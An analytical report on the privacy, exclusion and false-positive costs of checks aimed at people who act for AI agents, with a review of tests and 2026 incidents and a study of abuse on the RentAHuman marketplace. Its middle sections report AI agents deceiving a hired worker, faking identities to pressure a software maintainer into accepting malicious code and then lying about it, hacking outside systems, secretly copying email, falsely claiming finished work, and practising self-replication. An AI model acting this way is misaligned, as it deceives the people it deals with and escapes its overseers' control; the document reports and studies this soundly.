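# Civil-liberties and financial-exclusion costs of checks aimed at AI proxies

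## AI proxies, the checks proposed for them, and how checks exclude people

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that works toward a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can send messages, fill in forms and, if someone gives it a card number, spend money. It cannot physically enter a building, and because the law does not count it as a person, it has no passport to show a bank. For such tasks it needs an AI proxy, which is a person or organisation that acts for an AI system, knowingly or unknowingly.

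A gig worker who takes a job posted by an agent is an AI proxy. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a marketplace for such jobs, with tasks such as checking that a shop address exists and holding up a street sign for a photo. A person who opens a bank account and lets an agent move money through it is also a proxy, as is a company that rents servers in its own name and runs an agent's software on them. The agent might even have had the company set up. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the legal scholar Joshua Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to register a company and arrange its finances, and the business turns out to be a pyramid scheme that the user never asked for.

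A proxy acts for a principal. The principal is hidden when the checker, such as a bank or platform, cannot identify it. A hidden principal may be an AI system that has gone beyond its instructions, or a human who uses one to stay hidden. Often the proxy cannot identify the principal either. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied listings on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people, and concluded that workers there cannot reliably tell whether a human, an agent or an automated pipeline employs them.

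Criminal law already distinguishes people who knowingly help with a crime from those who help unknowingly. English law calls an unknowing helper an "innocent agent". Krook cites an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. Krook applies the doctrine to an AI agent that divides a terrorist plot into errands for different workers. One buys fertiliser and another buys a backpack, while others rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will take place and buy tickets to it. Every errand is legal, and no worker knows about the others. Krook places workers who suspect something but choose not to ask between knowing and innocent helpers, and a court might still find them guilty.

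Knowing and unknowing helpers pose different problems for anyone designing a check. A knowing helper can pass the check and then hand over the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group that offered "verified" accounts on Outlier, a platform that pays people to help train AI, and a man with a Kenyan number who wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him. The hidden principal was apparently a human looking for work, but an AI agent could use the same arrangement. An unknowing helper can pass without hiding anything. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* points out that a freelancer who registers a shell company passes background checks because the work is lawful. An identity check on that freelancer gives investigators a name to start from afterwards, but it is hard to see how it would prevent anything.

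### The checks and who has proposed them

Services could look for AI proxies with three kinds of check. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is how a service establishes who its customer is, usually from an identity document and sometimes a face scan. Task screening examines what jobs, payments or computing requests are for, and blocks or reviews those that match a risk pattern. Behaviour monitoring tracks how an account is used after sign-up. The table shows where each would apply.

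| | Gig platform | Payment system | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity at sign-up | The worker uploads a document; the platform could ask the same of whoever posts jobs | The customer shows a document to open an account | The customer names the company, and perhaps its owners |
| Task screening | Software or staff read a job before it goes live | The firm holds a payment whose purpose or recipient matches a pattern | The provider asks what a large order of computing power is for |
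| Behaviour monitoring | The platform looks for bursts of identical jobs, or logins from an unexpected country | The firm watches the flow of money and can freeze the account | The provider watches how much computing the customer uses, and for whom |

The effect of an identity check on a gig platform depends heavily on whether it applies to workers or to those who post jobs. Checking workers identifies the proxies, most of whom may be innocent. A check on those who post jobs comes closer to identifying the principal, though a human can also post on an agent's behalf.

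KYC comes from banking, and the earlier proposals to extend it to AI had little to do with proxies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) urged the US government to make sure that firms renting out compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, identify their clients. The aim was to let the government see who was developing the most advanced systems and to close gaps in export controls. The Biden administration later proposed that American cloud companies determine whether foreign entities were training AI models in US data centres. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Chinese competition as a particular focus, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*.

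A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is also meant for export control. The law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) that suppliers of advanced chips must ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres come from China or other listed countries. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that suppliers may need to look into their customers' customers, because the rule can apply to services provided through intermediaries. An intermediary that rents computing power for an undisclosed client is in the same position as an AI proxy. The rule was aimed at Chinese companies, but a rule against proxies at cloud providers would probably be similar.

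Proposals for AI agents themselves are more recent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) recommend research on "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They want this to give victims of an agent's actions someone to pursue, and businesses a reason to trust the agents they deal with. They stress that the link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for instance in a legal case.

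In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) went further, suggesting that an agent should have to show identification and extra information before it opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological material. The identification would be an agent identifier, a credential that ties the agent to a responsible person or company. They also discussed limits on agents' transactions and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, because they fear that agents could accumulate money faster than regulators can follow. But they called extending KYC across the whole economy "onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly", and noted that tight restrictions could push agents toward cryptocurrency. A service that wants to stop agents from posing as people has to check people as well, and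 they conceded that identity systems create friction for people who must prove that they are not agents.

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote simple content rules that a marketplace could use to screen its listings for fraud and impersonation jobs. Krook would instead hold both users and hired workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, even without criminal intent. Workers would then have a strong reason to vet their employers, but with far less information than a platform has.

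### Five ways a check does harm

Someone who has none of the documents a firm accepts for an identity check cannot finish signing up, and is refused before anyone asks whether they pose a risk. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) gives the World Bank's latest count of people without official identification as about 800 million, or one person in ten, down from 850 million in 2021 and 1 billion in 2017. Some 450 million of them are children whose births nobody registered, according to Biometric Update's *2.8B still excluded from digital ID as new gender gaps emerge*, and more than 400 million of the total live in Sub-Saharan Africa. Subtracting the children leaves roughly 350 million people, mostly adults, which is the relevant number for bank accounts and gig work. This is an estimate, because there is no single agreed measure of legal identity and the World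 Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* combines survey answers with official sources such as UNICEF.

People without identification already face such checks elsewhere. The World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification* reports that about 41% of adults without identification say they cannot buy a SIM card, which also rules out mobile money. An earlier edition, the *ID4D Global Dataset*, found 65 countries where banks require the national identity document to open an account. In that edition, the most common reason adults in low-income countries gave for having no identification was that they lacked the documents needed to apply (46%), followed by the distance to a registration point (44%) and the cost (40%).

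People who hold an identity document may still be excluded if the firm is far away and cannot verify it. According to Eichholtzer, over 2.8 billion people, 1.8 billion of them adults, lack access to an online digital ID. A platform that accepted only government digital credentials would exclude all of them, but many platforms accept a photograph of a passport, so an online check would not necessarily do so.

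People with perfectly good documents face another danger, which is that the check takes them for something they are not. A false positive is a legitimate person or task that a check flags as a threat. How much of a check's output consists of false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all people or tasks checked that really are what the check looks for. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real proxies that the check flags, and *f* for the share of legitimate people that it flags by mistake. The precision of the check, meaning the share of flagged cases that are real, is then:

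precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If 100 of a platform's million accounts belong to AI proxies, a check that flags 90% of proxies and 1% of everyone else will flag 90 proxies and 9,999 legitimate people. Fewer than 1% of its flags will be right. If 10,000 of the accounts belong to proxies, the same check will flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 legitimate people, so nearly half of its flags will be right. Nobody knows the base rate of AI proxies on any large service, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth. People who help an AI unknowingly are even harder to separate from other users, because their tasks look like everyone else's. A screen strict enough to stop Krook's fertiliser buyer would also stop many gardeners. A flagged gardener faces a short delay if the firm reviews the flag promptly, but loses the account and perhaps an income if nobody reviews it.

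Firms refuse some customers without reviewing them individually. A review takes staff time, and reviewing a small customer costs nearly as much as reviewing a large one. Suppose a review costs a firm $50 and the customer brings in $20 a year. If the firm also risks a fine for each bad customer it accepts, and pays no penalty for each good one it turns away, refusing the whole group is cheaper. In banking this is called de-risking. Customers who act for other people are especially expensive to review because the firm also has to check the people they act for. Jones Day notes that under the November 2026 export rule, a recipient's inability to supply enough information is a warning sign, just as a refusal is. An honest small business with poor records can therefore look the same as one that is hiding something.

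Checks can also affect people whom no firm refuses and no system flags, because some people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes this argument about cybersecurity. It uses the hypothetical case of an AI company that must ask a business customer how many of its accounts will do security work and of what sort, and must keep the customer's logs for at least 30 days. Cato expects the duty to cover both dangerous and routine security work, because regulators would struggle to tell them apart. It also expects some innovators to move to a field with less oversight, which would leave fewer people working on society's defences. Cato does not measure this effect, and doing so would be difficult because someone who decides against a project leaves no rejected application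 to count. Cato accepts KYC in narrow settings, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but objects to broad duties imposed before governments have properly tested heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practice.

The last kind of harm is data theft, which can happen years after the check. To verify people, a firm collects documents and sometimes face scans, and it may keep them to prove to a regulator that it did the checks. An intruder or a dishonest employee can then copy these records. People can't change their faces the way a bank can replace a stolen card number. Hadfield and colleagues raise this risk for their own proposal, particularly if the data sits in central registries, and advise collecting little data and setting clear rules for its use. A leak could also weaken the check itself, because stolen documents help anyone who wants to open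 an account in another person's name, as some knowing proxies and their principals would.

### The liberties at stake

Privacy is a person's control over who learns facts about them, and all three kinds of check reduce it for honest users and proxies alike. Anonymity is the freedom to speak or trade without giving one's name, and a mandatory identity check limits it even when the name is stored securely. Freedom of association is the freedom to choose whom to join, support and work with, and a record of a person's payments and jobs would reveal many of those choices. Equal treatment requires that a check not burden people more because of their nationality, sex or poverty, which is difficult when the check relies on documents that poor and rural people are less likely to have. Notice and appeal mean that a person whom a firm refuses or removes learns why and can take the case to someone who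 can reverse the decision. Without them, the 9,999 legitimate people in the example above cannot show that they are not among the 90 proxies.

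## What tests and incidents show about AI systems using people

An AI agent is misaligned when it pursues a goal in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. Much of the worry about AI proxies is that a misaligned agent could recruit people to provide a bank account or do physical work. Tests have shown that AI models have some of the skills this would take. But none of the incidents that AI companies and journalists had described by late November 2026 seems to involve a misaligned agent hiring anyone.

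### Shown in tests

The best-known test took place in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The testers had the model deal with a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA for it. Websites use these puzzles to keep out automated software. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, the model answered that it was a person with poor eyesight. The model did not think of hiring a human by itself, though the story is easy to retell that way.

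The testers instructed the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, according to *The TaskRabbit example* by ARC Evals, which ran the test and later became the research nonprofit METR. The researchers also gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a fake name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, and was forgiving when its commands were ambiguous.

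Within that set-up, the model wrote a job description offering $20, chose a worker from a list and answered his questions. When a second puzzle blocked the login, the model proposed in its written reasoning to give the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve puzzles. Later in the same conversation, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then gave the false answer about eyesight, which nobody had suggested. The plan failed because the puzzle expired before the model could submit the worker's solution. The model had already given the worker five stars and a 10% tip, and the researcher stopped there to avoid bothering him again.

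ARC Evals allowed this much help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the time, and it dropped the practice in later work. So the test is decent evidence that a 2023 model could manage a hired worker and deceive him without being told to, but not that a model would go looking for one. The worker was an AI proxy without knowing it, and checking his identity would have revealed nothing about who was hiring him. Checking the customer would have led to the researchers, since the account and the money were theirs.

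Two years later, in 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, looked at what an agent could do without such help. *RepliBench* measured the skills that an AI system would need for autonomous replication, which means copying itself to other computers and staying there outside human control. They divided the problem into four parts: getting money and computing power, extracting the model's own files from its developer's servers, starting copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families, using simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where possible.

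Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by the AI company Anthropic, did best of the five models. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

The most important result for AI proxies is that the models failed completely at a simple know-your-customer check, according to *RepliBench*, AISI's own summary of the work. The models could rent servers and send cryptocurrency, and they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But AISI inferred that a model would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers", which is another term for AI proxies. If identity checks keep software out of banks, a rogue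 agent has more reason to find a person who can pass them. The check then has to detect the arrangement between the two, which is much harder than detecting software.

This failure may understate what AI systems can do. Some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, and some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, so low benchmark scores may partly reflect unwillingness. The result also comes from models of early 2025 and may no longer hold, since AISI expected the next models to score substantially better on the identity check.

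AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows improvement on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These are overall rates, so a model could reach them and still fail at a particular obstacle, such as an identity check. The models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at starting copies and keeping them running. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

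AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to do so unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* notes that the institute had seen no evidence at that point of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

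Inclination became a more pressing question in the summer of 2026, when one of the institute's own tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to work through a simulated computer network, for example to find a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 attempts. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

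In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent posted endorsements from these accounts, some timed to look like independent feedback. When a user of GitHub, which hosts the project, pointed out the malware, the agent rewrote the history of its changes and claimed the malicious part was there by accident. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

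Approving the code would have made the maintainer an unknowing AI proxy. The agent also sent other people messages and files to get them to run malicious code, which would have had a similar effect. The test therefore shows a model trying to use people for a purpose they would have rejected, though nobody had told it to. The agent offered nobody a job or money, so this was not recruitment in the ordinary sense. It worked through GitHub accounts, email and a file-transfer service, so identity checks on gig workers and bank customers would have been irrelevant. The last obstacle was a human reviewer who looked at the code.

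The rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, is a poor estimate of how often an agent would do this elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody was monitoring the agents live. Mistakes in some of the prompts led agents to believe that there was no solution within the rules, but in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and went outside the rules anyway. AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

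Experts disagree about how to interpret this. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who sees the old problem of systems finding shortcuts that their designers failed to rule out. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the incident "extremely seriously". He suspects the behaviour is hard to fix, because similar behaviour has appeared at several companies that have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Mitchell's explanation accounts well for the agent attacking something, but less well for the runs in which it went after strangers even though a permitted route was open.

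### Seen in the world

AI agents already hire people, usually because their owners want them to. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that beer supplies were low and paid a person to deliver more. In San Francisco, an AI system called Luna managed a shop and its employees. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied about its actions and surveilled workers. Press coverage in the same entry mentions an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna treated people badly, but it had been assigned to run the shop, and its staff were not working for a hidden principal.

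Agents have not always managed to hire anyone, even with permission. Hayden Brown, chief executive of the freelancing site Upwork, said agents that tried to use the site were "not very good at it today", according to CDO Magazine. They struggled to create accounts and post jobs because they did not understand well enough what the work required. Her remark may already be out of date.

People also use automated channels to hire others for abusive jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of human operators doing this on the marketplace RentAHuman, but they classed misaligned agents as only "partially observed".

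The misaligned agents that made news in 2026 mostly broke into computers. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* lists the July attack on Hugging Face by around 700 OpenAI agents, probes of several US government websites, a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system, and a Meta model that hacked another company during a test after researchers accidentally connected it to the internet. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations its models might have affected. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts OpenAI's November 18 disclosure that an agent had written scripts to secretly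 copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

None of these accounts describes an agent recruiting or paying someone. The institute made a similar distinction in August. According to The Record, it believes the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved no deception directed at humans, which is part of what made its own test new.

One event from February 2026 comes closer. After the maintainer of a widely used Python library rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him. Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, reproduced part of the maintainer's account, in which he describes an attempt to shame him into accepting the changes and calls it the first case of its kind outside a laboratory. A reader replied that, without seeing the agent's instructions, nobody can know whether it acted on its own. That seems right, and the same doubt will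 arise whenever an agent with an unknown owner does something harmful. Either way, the agent was trying to coerce a person who had already refused, and it did not offer him a job.

The lack of reported recruitment cases is moderately good evidence that agents in laboratories have not been hiring people, but poor evidence about other agents. Companies and their victims found many of the 2026 incidents because a break-in leaves traces, such as strange network traffic or a changed file. A gig worker who is paid for a legal errand sees nothing unusual and has no reason to report it, so recruitment by an agent could go unnoticed for much longer than hacking. However, AI companies and testers keep detailed records of what their own agents do, and they have been searching them. The Record reports that AISI began scanning about 40,000 past test samples for similar behaviour. Such searches would have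 a good chance of finding recruitment by agents inside these organisations, but they would find nothing about an agent that a stranger runs on rented servers.

### Only argued

The claim that rogue agents could grow into a large and lasting population outside human control is still purely an argument. METR made it in November 2024, concluding that no decisive barrier would stop such agents from growing. The team behind that analysis disagreed about the threat, and METR has since given it a lower priority. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a barrier can be worth having without being decisive, and several weak barriers in a row may stop most attempts. RepliBench's identity check was a barrier of this kind in 2025. It stopped the models but would not have stopped a model with a willing human partner.

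Krook's argument about agents that hire people for crimes has the same status. In his first scenario, an agent sets up a pyramid scheme, and Krook argues that criminal law can punish nobody for it. The user never intended a crime, the developer did not foresee one, the agent has no legal personality, and the hired workers may not know about the crime. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. In the second scenario, the user does intend a crime and gets round the model's safeguards to plan a bank robbery, and hired workers rent and drive the van. Krook finds the law straightforward here, because the user is guilty whoever carries out the errands. In the third, a team of agents hires the workers, which makes it harder to trace who decided what.

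Krook supports these scenarios with real events. During training, an agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba began to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. In 2025, Anthropic found that Chinese hackers were using its Claude model to attack about thirty targets, a few of them successfully. In 2021, a man told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. Police later arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle. These events show that agents sometimes break rules unprompted, that criminals use them, and that chatbots can influence people. But none of the three involves an agent hiring a worker, and the man at Windsor brought the plan to the chatbot himself.

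Readers have raised several objections to Krook's argument. The first is that the law can do more than he suggests. A user whose agent committed fraud would almost certainly face civil claims, and criminal law sometimes extends to serious negligence. Courts have also long dealt with employers who told human workers to make money and did not ask how. This narrows the legal gap but does not quite close it, because a victim might receive compensation when nobody is guilty of a crime.

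Another objection is that human criminals could hire unsuspecting helpers in the same way. Some do, but it has not become a huge problem. Most crimes are hard to split into tasks so small that no helper notices anything, and a helper who deliberately ignores the signs can still be guilty. This is a strong point against the idea that AI proxies will soon be everywhere. It would be weaker if agents made it much easier to split a crime into errands and supervise them all, which is plausible, but neither Krook nor his critics offer evidence on this.

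Some readers also doubted that a model from a law-abiding company would do such a thing at all. An agent would have to recognise that its plan was objectionable and work out how to hide it from its workers, and these readers expected that only from a drastically misaligned model. Others thought an agent might blunder into something like insider trading without planning to deceive anyone. The institute's summer test made the first group's doubt less convincing. In that test, Mythos 5, a model from an established company, invented identities and covered its tracks to finish a task, although its cyber filters were switched off and the exercise was about hacking from the start.

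## Screening tasks on a marketplace where software hires people

Recruitment by an AI agent would be easiest to spot where agents advertise jobs openly, as they do on RentAHuman. Anyone can read the marketplace's listings, so researchers have counted the abusive ones and tested rules for blocking them.

### How the site works and who uses it

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on February 1, 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how an agent hires someone. A developer connects the agent to the site through an API, an interface that takes requests from software, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI agents to outside services. The agent can then search a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It either messages someone directly or posts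 a "bounty", a public listing with instructions and a price, and chooses among the people who apply. The site holds the money in escrow while the worker does the job. The worker then uploads proof, typically a photo with a time or location stamp, and the agent checks it and releases the payment.

In the site's first days, workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet to get paid, with "no traditional safeguards in place", according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. The site later added payment through Stripe, a conventional payment firm. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde*, customers pay an 18% fee on top of the price of the job. The article also says the site's terms make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does, including paying the people it hires.

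Most of the verification concerns workers. They could pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, and RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advises customers to check a profile's verification before choosing someone. None of these sources mentions a similar check on customers. The badge may have been a main source of income early on. On *RentAHuman*, a page run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of the launch, a measure that would include subscriptions but not fees on single jobs.

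The site also turns some workers away because of where they live. When the lawyer who wrote JURIST's commentary registered from Iran, the site showed a message that bounties were not available in his country, without citing a law and before he had applied for anything. He argues that compliance software often blocks far more than sanctions require, and that people in sanctioned countries are among those who need such work most.

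Reporters doubted from the start that many agents were hiring anyone. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site "probably just a gimmick". The News International counted about 80 active agents for 81,000 registered workers. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) repeated findings by the technology site Gizmodo that only a fraction of users had connected the wallet they needed to receive money, and that one of the "real companies" Liteplo named as customers was his own employer. *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers cut his rate to $5 an hour and still found the experience fruitless. When agents did contact him, he noticed that human founders were closely managing the supposedly autonomous bots to promote their AI start-ups.

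By late 2026 the site was still running, but it had probably stopped growing. Clubic saw more than 800,000 profiles in September, and the homepage showed 787,000 in early December. Neither figure shows how many people have earned anything. Tani put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500 in March. In October, Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper El País, called the site's success "symbolic for now". iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), which relays El País's reporting, says the founder acknowledged that people usually post the jobs. No AI had hired any of the four workers El País interviewed. If that is typical, a screen on this site would mostly examine requests made by people.

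### What Mehta and Deshkumar counted

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that were publicly visible on February 20, 2026, less than three weeks after the launch. Many listings sought more than one worker, and together they offered 12,049 places. The homepage showed the same total for "bounties", so the 11,300 bounties that Becher reported in March may well be places rather than listings.

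The first letters of each account's identifier depended on how its owner connected to the site. Accounts that used an ordinary web browser posted 204 of the listings, accounts with an API key posted 52, and accounts connected through MCP posted 47. Mehta and Deshkumar call the last two "programmatic channels", which together account for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

A programmatic channel shows that software submitted a listing, but a person may have decided to post it. A person can write a short script that posts ten jobs from a spreadsheet with an API key, or dictate a listing word for word to an agent connected through MCP. Conversely, an agent that operates a web browser looks like a human user, so Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound. That is right for automated posting, but the share of listings from autonomous AI systems could be far smaller, or even zero.

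Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further evidence. Programmatic accounts often posted in quick bursts, and one posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many listings reused the same template. Some told workers to send results to a web address that belonged to an automated system. In a few cases that address always points to the computer it is opened on, so no worker could have delivered anything there. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that the listing came from a program on the poster's own machine, which seems right, although a developer who forgot to change a test setting would leave the same trace. All three signs fit a human with a script as well as they fit an autonomous agent. Five accounts posted 49 of the 99 listings, so the sample also reflects a handful of early enthusiasts more than agents in general.

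The site's own labels didn't help workers, because it marked 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including every one from a programmatic channel. Labels had become more varied by May 31. On that date, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 72 had a label naming an agent or bot, with only 20 different names among them. But users or the platform supply these labels, and nobody verifies them.

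To find abuse, two coders separately read all 303 listings in the February sample and marked each as "security-relevant" or not. They disagreed on 24, discussed those, and left a listing unmarked if they still could not agree. Mehta and Deshkumar report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

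The reported kappa does not fit the other numbers. With 24 disagreements, observed agreement is about 92%. If each coder marked about a sixth of the listings, matching the final share, chance agreement is about 72% and kappa is roughly 0.72. That is still decent agreement, but weaker than reported.

They then sorted the listings into six classes of abuse.

| Class | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
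|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email and phone accounts in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Sit job interviews and work meetings as another person |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier with the location recorded |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with 500 places on offer |
| Passcode requests | 1 | $60 | Help with the one-time codes that protect logins |
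| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median price of all the listings, including honest ones, was $25 after Mehta and Deshkumar removed two joke listings priced at around a million dollars. Their summary wrongly gives this as the median price of the abuses. Four of the six classes of abuse, with 30 of the 35 entries in the table, had medians between $1 and $13, so most of the abuse cost less than $25.

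Some of these jobs would clearly create AI proxies if an agent were behind them. One listing offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account at a financial company, and 35 people applied. A worker who accepted would pass the company's know-your-customer check honestly and then hand the account to a stranger. The referral listings also required workers to complete an identity check. More careful document checks would not stop either kind of job, but someone who read the listing could stop it before it began.

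### Seven rules and one false positive

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to do this reading automatically, using keyword patterns and simple thresholds. The first rule flagged 8 listings for language about creating accounts, and the second flagged 4 for shared passwords and similar details. The third flagged 18 that moved payment or contact off the site, for instance to WhatsApp or Telegram. The fourth flagged 1 for a request involving login codes, and the fifth flagged 2 for impersonation or unusual demands for confidentiality. The sixth flagged 35 that sought many workers at a low price, and the seventh flagged 5 that paid people to follow social media accounts.

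Many listings triggered more than one rule, so the rules flagged 52 listings in total rather than 73. Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 of the 52 as abuse and one, flagged by the sixth rule, as a false positive. The other six rules could have flagged at most 38 listings on their own. The sixth rule is also the least informative about what a job is for, since a consumer survey or a leaflet campaign may also need many people for little money.

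The error rate depends on what the single false positive is divided by. Mehta and Deshkumar divide it by all 303 listings and get 0.3%, but 51 of those listings count as abuse and could not have been false positives. Dividing by the 252 that the coders considered harmless gives 0.4%, the chance that an honest customer's listing is flagged. Dividing by the 52 flagged listings gives 1.9%, the chance that a moderator who acts on a flag is wrong. This last figure is low partly because a sixth of the listings counted as abuse, and it would be much higher on a site where abuse is rare.

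All three figures are probably too optimistic. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings, then scored the rules on those same listings. They present this order as a safeguard against circularity. It mostly keeps the rules from influencing the labels, but the labels could still influence the rules, because people who already know which 51 listings they want to catch can easily write patterns that catch them. A fair test would use new listings, ideally from posters who know the rules and are trying to evade them. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful poster could rephrase a request or split a large listing into small ones.

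The rules also influenced some of the labels. One coder had found two of the flagged listings borderline, and the coders confirmed them as abuse only after the rules had caught them. Mehta and Deshkumar also did not count obvious test posts and spam as false positives. That is reasonable for a moderator who wants such posts removed anyway, but a newcomer trying out the site would disagree. One error in 252 is also too few to give a precise rate. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be as high as about 2.2%, so 10,000 honest listings might produce 40 false flags or as many as 220.

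YeckehZaare's study compared keyword rules on this site with labels from people who could not see what the rules had found. The rules were designed to detect what evidence a listing requires from workers, not to detect abuse. They correctly flagged only 25 of the 241 listings that required proof of identity, or 10.4%. They also flagged 169 listings for requiring proof of location, but the human reviewers rejected 120 of those flags. YeckehZaare concludes that these rules are not ready for use at scale. Rules for abuse may well do better, since someone who wants a hundred email accounts has to ask for them in some form, but these results are a reason to doubt a near-perfect score.

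### When a soft drink is security-relevant

The larger problem is with the labels. One listing, posted through MCP under the name "Clawdia", asked someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Both coders independently marked it as security-relevant, along with a listing that asked workers to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours. The second listing came from an automated system that posted seven of the twelve listings in the reconnaissance class, all seven directed at a public library. There was much better reason for alarm about another of the twelve, which asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

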